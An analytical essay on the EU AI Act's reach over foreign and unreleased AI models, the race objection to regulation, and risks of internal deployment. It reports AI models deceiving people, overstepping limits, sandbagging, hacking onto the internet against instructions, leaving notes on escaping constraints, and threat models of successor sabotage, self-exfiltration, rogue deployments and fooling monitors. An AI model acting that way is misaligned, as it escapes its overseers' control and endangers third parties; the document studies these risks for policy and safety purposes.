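# AI risks that market-access and extraterritorial rules do not reach

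## Rules that follow the market, and the race objection they are meant to answer

A government that wants to regulate artificial intelligence can bind the companies on its own territory, as most law does. It can also bind anyone who sells into its market, wherever the seller is based. Such rules are market-triggered, meaning that a company takes on duties when it sells, supplies or puts a product to use there. They are usually also extraterritorial, meaning that they bind people and companies outside the state's territory.

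The European Union's AI Act is the best-known case. The European Commission, in *Scope and objectives*, calls it the world's first comprehensive law for AI. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts detailed requirements on "high-risk" products like software that screens job applicants. It also sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models. These models, which include the ones behind popular chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The most capable of them count as having "systemic risk", which the Commission says includes help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control.

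One argument against regulating AI at all, the race objection, is that a country that restricts its own developers loses ground to unrestricted rivals. Supporters of market-triggered rules often offer them as an answer. The answer has merit, but the rules apply only once a model is sold, and a model can escape human control or help someone plan an attack before then.

### The race objection

President Donald Trump stated the race objection briefly in Ireland on 13 September 2026. A day earlier Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation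 Can Wait*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, agreed that "some guardrails" were needed but raised the same concern about losing the American edge.

Vice President JD Vance had already told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the technology (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). In a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published that November, the host had described business leaders who argue that the United States must lift its AI rules quickly or lose to China.

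The argument has four premises, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Safety rules cost a developer money, staff and above all time.
2. A country can impose that cost on its own developers but not on their rivals abroad.
3. The lead is short enough that the cost could decide who is ahead.
4. Being ahead matters a great deal, for military and economic strength and for whose habits and rules the rest of the world ends up with.

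If all four hold, the country that regulates gives up its lead without gaining safety, because a developer beyond its power builds the dangerous system anyway. Someone can therefore take the dangers very seriously and still conclude that a rule at home makes things worse.

On the third premise, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the investor who formerly held that White House role, thinks the American lead is only six to nine months. If he is right, a review that delayed each new model by three months would use up between a third and a half of the lead, whereas the same review would hardly matter if the lead were five years.

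Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, makes a version of the race objection that is harder to dismiss because he wants regulation. He told a hearing in December 2026 that Congress must regulate and tax AI, but conceded, "We can't do that if the best AI isn't American". According to EdexLive's report, *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, his reason is that Chinese models would then become the default. On this view the lead makes regulation possible, and a country that loses its lead by regulating early may later have nobody left to regulate.

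Khanna's own solution is a treaty with China that includes verification. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, likewise hopes for "mutual slowing" by the two countries. The main appeal of a market-triggered rule is that it doesn't need Beijing's agreement, as both of these proposals do.

People who hold the race objection don't reject extraterritorial rules as such, either. In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as saying "robust regulation", which would be a much wider claim. Days before, his Commerce Department had issued a rule that would make data-centre operators in Singapore,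 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil get an American licence before they export advanced AI chips to customers there. So Washington also writes rules for companies on other continents, in this case to keep American computing power from China and slow its rival down.

### The reply: the same duties for every seller

A market-triggered rule undercuts the second premise. If the duty applies to sales in a market, foreign companies that sell there must meet it too, so domestic companies are at no disadvantage in that market. A company that moves its head office abroad still has the duty if it keeps selling there.

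The central provision is paragraph 1(a) of the EU AI Act's *Article 2*. It applies to "providers", roughly the organisations that develop an AI system or model and bring it out under their own name, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" in the Union or in a third country. Two events can set off the duties:

- *Placing on the market* means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the Union market for the first time.
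- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (the person or body that will use it), or for the provider's own use, in the Union.

A model is the trained core, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot with its website and filters. In Article 2(1)(a), "putting into service" applies only to systems, so a general-purpose model on its own is covered only when it is placed on the market. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's official journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended Article 2's provisions on regulated products and personal data but did not change this condition.

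The European Commission reads "placing on the market" fairly broadly in its guidelines, which the law firm Freshfields summarises in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A developer places a model on the market when it offers access over the internet through an API (which lets other companies' software call the model), uploads the model to a public repository, copies it onto a customer's own machines, or builds it into a chatbot that people in the Union can reach. Free release counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. If a developer supplies its model to a firm outside the Union that builds a product on it and sells the product in Europe, the Commission will generally still treat the developer as the model's provider, with the duties that follow, unless the developer clearly excluded such use. The guidelines don't bind a court, but the Commission will base its enforcement on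 them.

If Chinese models became the default in America, as Khanna worries they might, their makers would be supplying the American market, and an American rule of the European type would bind them along with everyone else. But Congress might lack a practical way to enforce it, particularly for models that anyone can download and run without further contact with the maker, which is the kind of Chinese model Khanna complained about.

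The EU's practical leverage over AI providers comes from fines and control of market access. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with turnover above €500 million. Because it applies to worldwide turnover, a large foreign company can't reduce its maximum fine by keeping its European business small. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

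The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information that month, to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Later in the year the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, about incidents during their testing, and a spokesperson confirmed that both had replied, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The rule therefore does affect foreign developers, and some of their defenders think it burdens them too much. Trump, for example, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Even if the duties are formally equal, they will fall mostly on whichever country has the most large developers, and its government may well treat that as an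 attack.

### The Brussels effect

Article 2 binds the foreign company only for what it brings to Europe. A separate, economic claim is that the company will then often behave the same way everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called this the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards to the rest of the world without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. Columbia Law School's account, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts this market pressure with treaties and sanctions. A manufacturer that must meet the European standard to sell in Europe finds it cheaper to run one production line than two, so buyers in other countries get the European version.

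It doesn't always happen. Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market has to be large. "Few companies can afford to abandon trading with Europe", she told an interviewer in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*.
- The state needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the skill and the powers to enforce what it writes.
- It needs the political will to write strict rules.
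- The rule has to aim at something that can't leave. Consumers stay where they are; capital moves to a friendlier country.
- The company's conduct has to be hard to divide, so that a single worldwide standard pays better than a separate version for each market.

For AI, the last two conditions are only partly met. European customers can't leave, but developers can build models wherever there are chips and electricity. Divisibility depends largely on the duty. A developer that thoroughly tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model that Americans and Brazilians will use. Content labels, however, can be switched on for one region. A company can also decline to release a model in Europe, in which case the European duty changes nothing elsewhere.

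### Two developers

Suppose a company in Lyon and another in Seoul each build an AI model. Each does this through a training run, in which a program processes a huge amount of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called model weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Once the model works, the company's staff will probably start using it to write code or help with research, well before customers see it. Use that stays inside the organisation that developed the model is called internal deployment.

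Both companies train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, and sell access to it in the EU through an API. Both must therefore evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings that house it against intrusion. If the Seoul company turns over €20 billion a year, a tenth of it in Europe, and the Lyon company turns over €200 million, the Commission could fine the Seoul company up to €600 million for a breach and the Lyon company up to €15 million.

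The rule does not affect the two firms equally. The maximum fine is 7.5% of turnover for the Lyon firm and 3% for the Seoul firm, and paperwork is a heavier burden on a small firm. The Seoul firm could also give up the tenth of its business that is in Europe and carry on, which a company with most of its customers there could not do. Still, if the Seoul firm left, the Lyon firm would have one less competitor at home. The reply to the race objection holds up well for competition over European customers. In the competition to build the most capable model, however, the rule's hold on companies depends on facts that can easily change.

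A few months earlier, the same Seoul company had finished its training run but had not yet offered the model to anyone. Its engineers used the model every day, and its testers ran it in simulated networks to see how well it could hack. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. How much internal use the Act still covers is disputed, partly because the Commission treats some of it as placing on the market. The Lyon company gets the same exclusion, so nobody in Europe can complain of a handicap at this stage, but people in Europe also have little protection if a test goes wrong.

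The Seoul company might never sell the model, because it is worth more as a private research tool. A delayed release at least lets the AI Office start asking questions eventually, but here there is no release, and threatening to restrict the model's availability in Europe has no effect because it isn't available there. More realistically, a company would sell an older model in Europe and keep a stronger one for itself. The AI Office could then contact the company, but might have no legal duty to enforce for the stronger model. European legislators could respond with a development-triggered rule, whose duties begin when a developer trains or holds a model. But such a rule would cover the company in Lyon and not the one in Seoul, so the second premise of the race objection would be true again.

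Theft breaks the link in a different way. Both companies may sell in Europe and comply with every rule, but an intruder can still copy the Seoul company's weights. The Act requires the provider, here the victim, to maintain cybersecurity. The intruder runs the copy on private machines, has placed nothing on any market, and has no licence or reputation to protect. If the intruder works for a rival developer, that rival gets the result of an expensive training run for the cost of a break-in. In that case, a strict security rule would have protected the lead.

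The owner may also be a state. A defence ministry might train its own model, or have the Seoul company build a system for it. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers French and Korean ministries alike, as well as private contractors. Even without it, market access would give the EU little leverage over a ministry, which has no European customers to lose and no turnover on which to base a 3% fine. If the Seoul company also sells the system to hospitals or banks in the EU, however, its use is no longer exclusively military, and the Act applies to those sales.

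## What AI companies do with models they have not released

Engineers at real AI companies, like those at the imaginary company in Seoul, work with new models every day before customers can use them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish this internal deployment from development because the model already does useful work for the company, even if its engineers are still improving it.

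*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that testing shortly before release doesn't suit AI. A company that only stores a powerful model or uses it internally can already endanger people who aren't its customers, because a thief can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or the model can act against its developers' wishes. With most products, what happens before release is the maker's own business. Carmakers, for example, can run crash tests shortly before sale because the tests protect future buyers.

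### From training run to daily use

A model becomes useful well before its developers finish it. After a long initial training run, called pretraining, further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Developers save copies along the way, so staff can work with one while training continues on another.

Anthropic staff, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, from 24 February 2026 (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic first put it through a 24-hour review, which included a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding what it can do.

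Staff often get a version with fewer safeguards. Developers train public chatbots to refuse harmful requests, add content filters, and restrict how customers may use them. These safeguards hinder employees' work, so companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, according to Kwon and Casper. Safety testers need these models too. To test how much Mythos Preview could help with dangerous biology, Anthropic gave a helpful-only copy to some participants in a virology trial and compared them with others who had an older Claude model or no AI.

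The internal version of a model can also do more than the version customers use, which they reach through an interface that limits and logs requests. An internal research system may read the company's private code, write new code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. Each of these permissions makes the system more useful and gives it another way to do damage.

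Companies then use the unreleased model to help build the next one. It can write training code, generate training data and grade the answers of the model in training. Dario Amodei has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper therefore argue that how staff use an unreleased model helps determine which model the public gets next, and how soon.

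Outsiders have to infer much of what AI companies do with unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) describes internal models with weaker safeguards and wider permissions, but calls this account speculative. Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview have since confirmed that helpful-only copies exist. But regulators still can't find out for themselves which systems a company uses internally or what it lets those systems do.

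An internal model also has no release date from which legal duties could start. Engineers can retrain it and connect it to new tools at any time, because no customer needs a stable version. Delaney and colleagues warn that many small changes can add up to a much riskier system than the one the company assessed. Even a careful company therefore has to decide how much change calls for a new check.

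### How long models stay inside

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023, so its staff could see the jump in ability before outsiders could. According to *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI had finished pretraining the model about seven months before the launch.

The gap between internal use and public release has probably shrunk since. METR got access to GPT-5 three weeks before its release in August 2025, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff got it. The public heard about it sooner only because of a leak, which led Fortune (2026) to report in late March on a draft announcement and on Anthropic's view that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic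 then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release, so most people had no date for getting access.

How much models improve during the wait before release matters more than how many weeks the wait lasts. Suppose the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months. A model with a six-week lead can then complete tasks about 27% longer, and one with a six-month lead can complete tasks nearly three times as long. If progress speeds up, a shorter wait can hide as large a difference as a longer one did before.

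AI companies need revenue, and a rival's launch can push them to release a model early. But they have good reason not to sell a model that speeds up AI research, because it would also help their competitors, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues. Google, for example, gave its engineers a coding assistant trained on the company's own data and kept it internal.

If being ahead in AI is as valuable as people who hold the race objection believe, companies have even more reason to sell an older model and keep the best one for themselves, as the Seoul company might.

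### Sabotage and rogue deployments

An AI system that helps build its successor can also damage it. Suppose a company asks its internal model to write the tests that the next model must pass, and the tests leave out one kind of deception. The next model passes, the engineers see only good results, and staff ask the new model to write the following set of tests. Delaney and colleagues list other ways a model could cause damage, such as poisoning the artificial data that its successor learns from or corrupting the training code. The damage could compound from one generation to the next.

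Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call this "successor sabotage". They also describe "self-exfiltration", in which a model leaks its own code out of the company, and "internal rogue deployment", in which it runs unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes one way this could start, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) writes malware that spreads through the development computers. A rogue employee could also write such malware.

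Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* suggests that a model is more likely to weaken human oversight by trying too hard to follow its orders than out of hostility. It may work out that it has to keep running to finish the job, and so reduce oversight a little at a time. The article also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints.

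METR looked for such behaviour inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researchers examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. They tested ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

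Agents finished projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or hunting for security flaws. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

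METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which it defined as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

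One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, a monitor that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning in words on hard tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade monitors this way.

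This is reassuring only as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Delaney and colleagues record at least two accidents in which Anthropic trained models against their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide a plan rather than drop it. Mythos Preview was among the models affected, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the accident had changed that model's reasoning in general.

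METR's conclusion also covers rogue deployments better than it covers quiet sabotage. An agent that falsified one result during an assigned task would be running with permission, so it would not count as a rogue deployment. Because nobody knows the answer to a research question beforehand, a slightly wrong answer attracts little attention. In spring 2026, much of the reassurance came from the agents' poor stealth, which may improve.

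METR carried out a second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The first depended on four companies agreeing to give METR access, and a fifth could have declined.

### Misuse by staff

People can misuse an internal model as well. An employee with a helpful-only copy of a model like Mythos Preview has a hacking tool that most defenders have never seen and that won't refuse requests. Delaney and colleagues break the danger down into means, motive and opportunity, so a company has to ask how much the model adds to what an employee could already do, how well it vets its staff, and whether its access limits and logs would prevent or expose misuse. METR argued more broadly in its 2025 post that society probably doesn't want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems.

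How much danger an unreleased model adds depends on how far ahead of public models it is. If an employee could do the same harm with a model that anyone can rent, the unreleased one adds little danger. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to compare their internal systems with public ones, and to argue that the extra risk is small rather than that there is no risk. The extra risk can still be large if the internal system is a model the public already uses but without its safeguards.

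Carelessness can expose a company's internal models. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers.

Publishing a detailed account of who has access to unreleased models and how the company monitors those people would help a malicious employee. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies send that part of their reports to regulators in confidence. Stix and colleagues set aside insider misuse and focus on what the company as a whole might become.

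### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues worry about a scenario in which a company uses its best model for AI research. The model helps build a better one, which is also a better researcher, and the company uses that one to build the next. Each round could take less time than the last. The company doesn't need to sell any of these models to benefit from them, so outsiders would keep judging progress by products that fell further behind the company's best model.

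If AI companies use unreleased models to help build new ones, a model with goals its developers never intended could pass its flaws on to later models faster than staff could find them. Even if the process works as planned, a small group of people could gain enormous power before any government knew it was happening.

How close this is depends on how much of the research AI already does, and the best-known figures come from the companies. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer. Amodei had earlier put the AI-written share at about 90%, in a statement Kwon and Casper cite. The later figure is no higher, so the two may not measure the same thing.

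OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small.

None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The project now takes 68 hours, so it moves about one and a half times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code. The other 60 hours are spent choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting results, and METR found agents much weaker at the strategic judgement this work needs. An AI that could also do this work would speed up research far more. OpenAI aims to build one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the goal for "a true automated AI researcher".

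Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report more informative measures, such as how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same performance, and how AI systems, people, and teams of both compare on matched research tasks. METR has proposed working with developers to measure how much automation speeds up the growth of AI capabilities inside their companies. Without such measurements, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research had barely started or was well under way.

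### The case for testing in private

A rule that pushed companies to release their models sooner would be a poor answer to these problems. Someone has to test a model before the public uses it, and it makes sense for that to be the people who can switch it off. AI Frontiers warns about hidden models but calls the months of internal testing a good thing, and describes the wait as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare for new abilities. Anthropic planned to use Mythos Preview in this way, giving organisations that defend software a head start so that they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools.

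METR agrees that testing before release is probably necessary and that keeping a model's existence quiet offers some protection against theft. It objects mainly to the timing, because a company that lets its staff use a model widely before testing it for dangerous abilities has already run the risk. METR therefore asks for tests before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks for tight security from the moment the model exists, since a thief can take the weights even if staff stop using the model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came before widespread internal use, as METR recommends, although a day is not long to look for abilities that a model may be hiding.

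An episode at OpenAI in 2026 gives some support to both sides. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, logged its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and then put it back into use. No law required the company to do this, and the withdrawal hindered its research. But OpenAI appears not to have told the public until at least ten weeks after the incident, by Transformer's count, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical results without mentioning the problem.

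## How far the EU AI Act reaches models that are not sold

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Whether it covers a model that a company uses but doesn't sell depends on a few definitions and on one recital, a numbered paragraph in the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Matteo Pistillo (2026) gives arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act reaches much of what companies do with unreleased models.

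In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that a model it kept purely for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. Eliška Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, starts from that case and argues that a company can't assume a model is outside the EU AI Act just because it stays in-house. She thinks the Act's reach over in-house models is especially important for AI systems that build new versions of themselves, since that work often happens inside the company.

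### What the articles cover

Article 2(1) defines the Act's scope, and three of its points could catch unreleased AI:

- Point (a) is the provision on providers, with its two triggers of placing on the market and putting into service.
- Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and a company can be the deployer of a system it built.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers in other countries if the output their system produces "is used in the Union".

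Points (b) and (c), like the words on putting into service, mention only systems.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as a "first making available". Under Article 3(10), a company makes a system or model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. Putting into service, under Article 3(11), includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "own use" are the clearest sign that a company can take on duties without having a customer.

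Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

Articles 2(6) and 2(8) then exclude some activities from the Act. Article 2(8) concerns work done on a model, and excludes research and testing outside real-world conditions until the company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) concerns work done with a model, and excludes systems and models that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

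### The narrow reading

Suppose a company connects its newest model to its code, and its engineers in Europe use the model every day. On the narrow reading of the Act, the company has put a system into service but has not placed a model on the market, so its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model have not begun.

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) supports the narrower reading, under which the Act's rules for models do not cover a model used only inside the company that built it. The article mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models, and a court could assume the omission was deliberate. Recital 97 adds that the duties for model providers should apply once the model is on the market. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the exclusion in Article 3(63) to mean that a model used solely for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market is not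 a general-purpose model under the Act. Few people would say that a company had put a product on the market by giving it to its own staff, and Pistillo admits that this natural meaning raises doubts about his wider interpretation.

The exclusion in Article 3(63) is too limited to support the narrow reading, though. Recital 97 limits it to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. It covers a model that engineers are still training and testing, but not one that also drafts contracts for the legal department.

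The narrow reading leaves the internal system within the Act, but few detailed duties apply when it is used to develop AI. The detailed requirements for systems apply to high-risk uses, which do not include writing training code. The duties to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents fall on the model's provider. The company would therefore have detailed duties if its assistant ranked job applicants, but hardly any if the assistant helped to design its successor.

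### Pistillo's broader reading

Pistillo reaches the model through the system, in four steps:

1. Companies rarely use a bare model. To be of much use, it needs an interface, access to files and tools, and permission to act, which make it part of a system.
2. A company that gives its staff in the Union access to the system supplies it for "own use in the Union", and so puts it into service.
3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
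4. Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers the model, and the duties for general-purpose models apply.

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which combines Gemini models with other software, illustrates the first step. The company has used it to make its data centres, its chip designs and the training of those Gemini models more efficient. A Gemini model could not have done this work without the other software.

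The third step is the easiest to challenge because it rests on a recital. Pistillo notes that a recital can't override an article in EU law, and he uses this rule to reject a loose phrase in recital 109 that might otherwise widen the research exception. A company could argue that Article 3(10) requires supply in the course of a commercial activity and that, by the same rule, a recital can't extend the article to a model that nobody outside the company has received.

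Pistillo could reply that recital 97 explains the definition without contradicting it. He cites a 1989 ruling in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that a recital may help interpret a rule. Article 3(10) also includes free supply, so the definition doesn't require a sale. A court could accept this argument, but only by choosing between two reasonable interpretations.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the third step. EU guidance on product rules describes a commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and the EU's deforestation regulation expressly includes goods for use in a trader's own business. If the same holds for AI, a company places a model on the market as soon as its staff in the Union use it for work. Pistillo finds this less persuasive, since it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and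 putting into service.

Finally, he warns that if the Act excluded both internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate weaker technology more than stronger technology, because it would still cover a company's internal systems that use narrower models. A defender of the narrow reading can reduce this imbalance by exempting only the model and keeping the system in scope. But much of it would remain, because the duties aimed at the worst dangers apply to the model.

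### "Purely internal processes"

Pistillo quotes another sentence of Recital 97 only in a footnote, but it may matter more than the one he relies on. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption applies even to a model the company has built into a system. If so, Pistillo's third step fails for some of the internal uses he wants to cover.

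The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate the exemption as a test for when a company places a model on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company does so if its internal use of the model is essential to something it provides to others, or affects people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites the guidelines' example of a model "used for internal processes" to support his wider argument about business use, but he omits the example's conditions. With those conditions, the example doesn't cover every business use, so it gives him less support.

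If a company uses its unreleased model to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin, the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market because the ranking affects the applicants' rights. If staff use the model only to summarise their own meeting notes, the exemption probably applies.

Automated AI research is a harder case because neither the recital nor the FAQ defines "essential". Suppose the unreleased model writes training code and generates data for a chatbot that the company will sell. The company could argue that the model isn't essential because it built earlier chatbots without such help. The Commission could answer that the chatbot would not exist in its present form without the model. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code would help the Commission in such a dispute, since the company would struggle to call that share of the work incidental.

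If the unreleased model helps to build a second model that the company also keeps for itself, no third party receives a product, so the work isn't essential to one, however dangerous either model may be. A lawyer might argue that a model able to attack hospitals affects people's rights, but the recital is about what the company uses a model for, and until someone uses the model for an attack, the danger comes from what it could do. The Commission's test therefore works best for internal AI close to a product, and worst for the series of secret successor models that worries Stix and colleagues.

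Only the Court of Justice can authoritatively decide how far the AI Act reaches models that are not sold. Pistillo called the question open in May 2026, ten months after the guidelines, and Andrš was still arguing about it in September.

### Research done with a model

A company that uses an unreleased model for AI research might also rely on Article 2(6), the exception for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow because the company must have developed the system or model specifically for scientific research and put it into service for that purpose alone. A model that writes training code and also drafts press releases, for example, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 confirms that systems that don't meet these conditions stay under the Act even when used for research.

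The Act doesn't define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can extend to trials in full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

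The tests would exempt small AI experiments that don't aim at a better product. One example is training a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. Another is OpenAI's training of a set of models with most of their weights forced to zero, which made it easier to see how they worked inside. Research on using chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current models through further training, would be product-oriented.

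Pistillo raises good objections to his own analogy. Scientific research can go far beyond laboratory scale, as it does at the Large Hadron Collider. Under the EU's data protection law, courts should interpret scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. If a court followed that law instead of REACH, most of what an AI company's research staff do might count as scientific, and only the words "sole purpose" would limit the exception. Purpose is also hard to judge in advance, because a new learning method may begin as pure research and become the basis of a product a year later.

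The research exception applies to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that, because of the word "or", it might cover a dedicated research system even if that system runs on a general-purpose model. Another chapter in the same commentary takes a different view. If Pistillo's suggestion is right, a company could build its newest model into an automated researcher, give that system no other task, and claim the exception. It would still have to show that the research was scientific. If it planned to use the results in a commercial model, Pistillo would call the work product-oriented.

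Article 2(8) raises a different problem, because a company can test a model and use it at the same time. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of releasing several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with more people using them over time. Anthropic was still developing the model, which supports applying the Article 2(8) exclusion, but its staff were already using it, which supports treating it as put into service.

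Pistillo has become less certain about how much training the Act exempts. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his earlier memorandum by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put the initial training run and all later training before deployment outside the Act. His 2026 chapter says that Article 2(8) may exempt all of these activities or only some. On either reading, the exemption ends when the company puts the system into service, including for its own staff.

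### Duties that start before release

Some duties begin before a sale if the company intends to make one. A provider must reduce systemic risk and secure the model throughout its lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the first large pre-training run. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide, applies the same timing to model providers' ordinary duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

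A model's lifecycle under the Act is easier to understand as the period for which the provider must answer, because not every duty can fall due on the first day of training, when the company has little to summarise. Once the company places the model on the market, the AI Office can ask how it handled risks during training and internal use. A company that intends to sell in the EU therefore has reason to do this work early. A company that never sells there, and does not otherwise come under the Act, does not have to answer for that period.

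Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Freshfields concludes that this duty can arise before training ends. A company usually knows how much computing power a run will take before it releases the model, so if the duty began only at release, the clause about knowing in advance would have almost no effect.

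The duty still falls only on a "provider", which for a general-purpose model means someone who places it on the market. The FAQ describes notice as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market". Together, these passages require notice before release for a model intended for European customers, but not for one the company will use only in America. A company that says it hasn't decided whether to offer a model in Europe can probably put off notice for some time, because an outsider would find it hard to prove what it intended.

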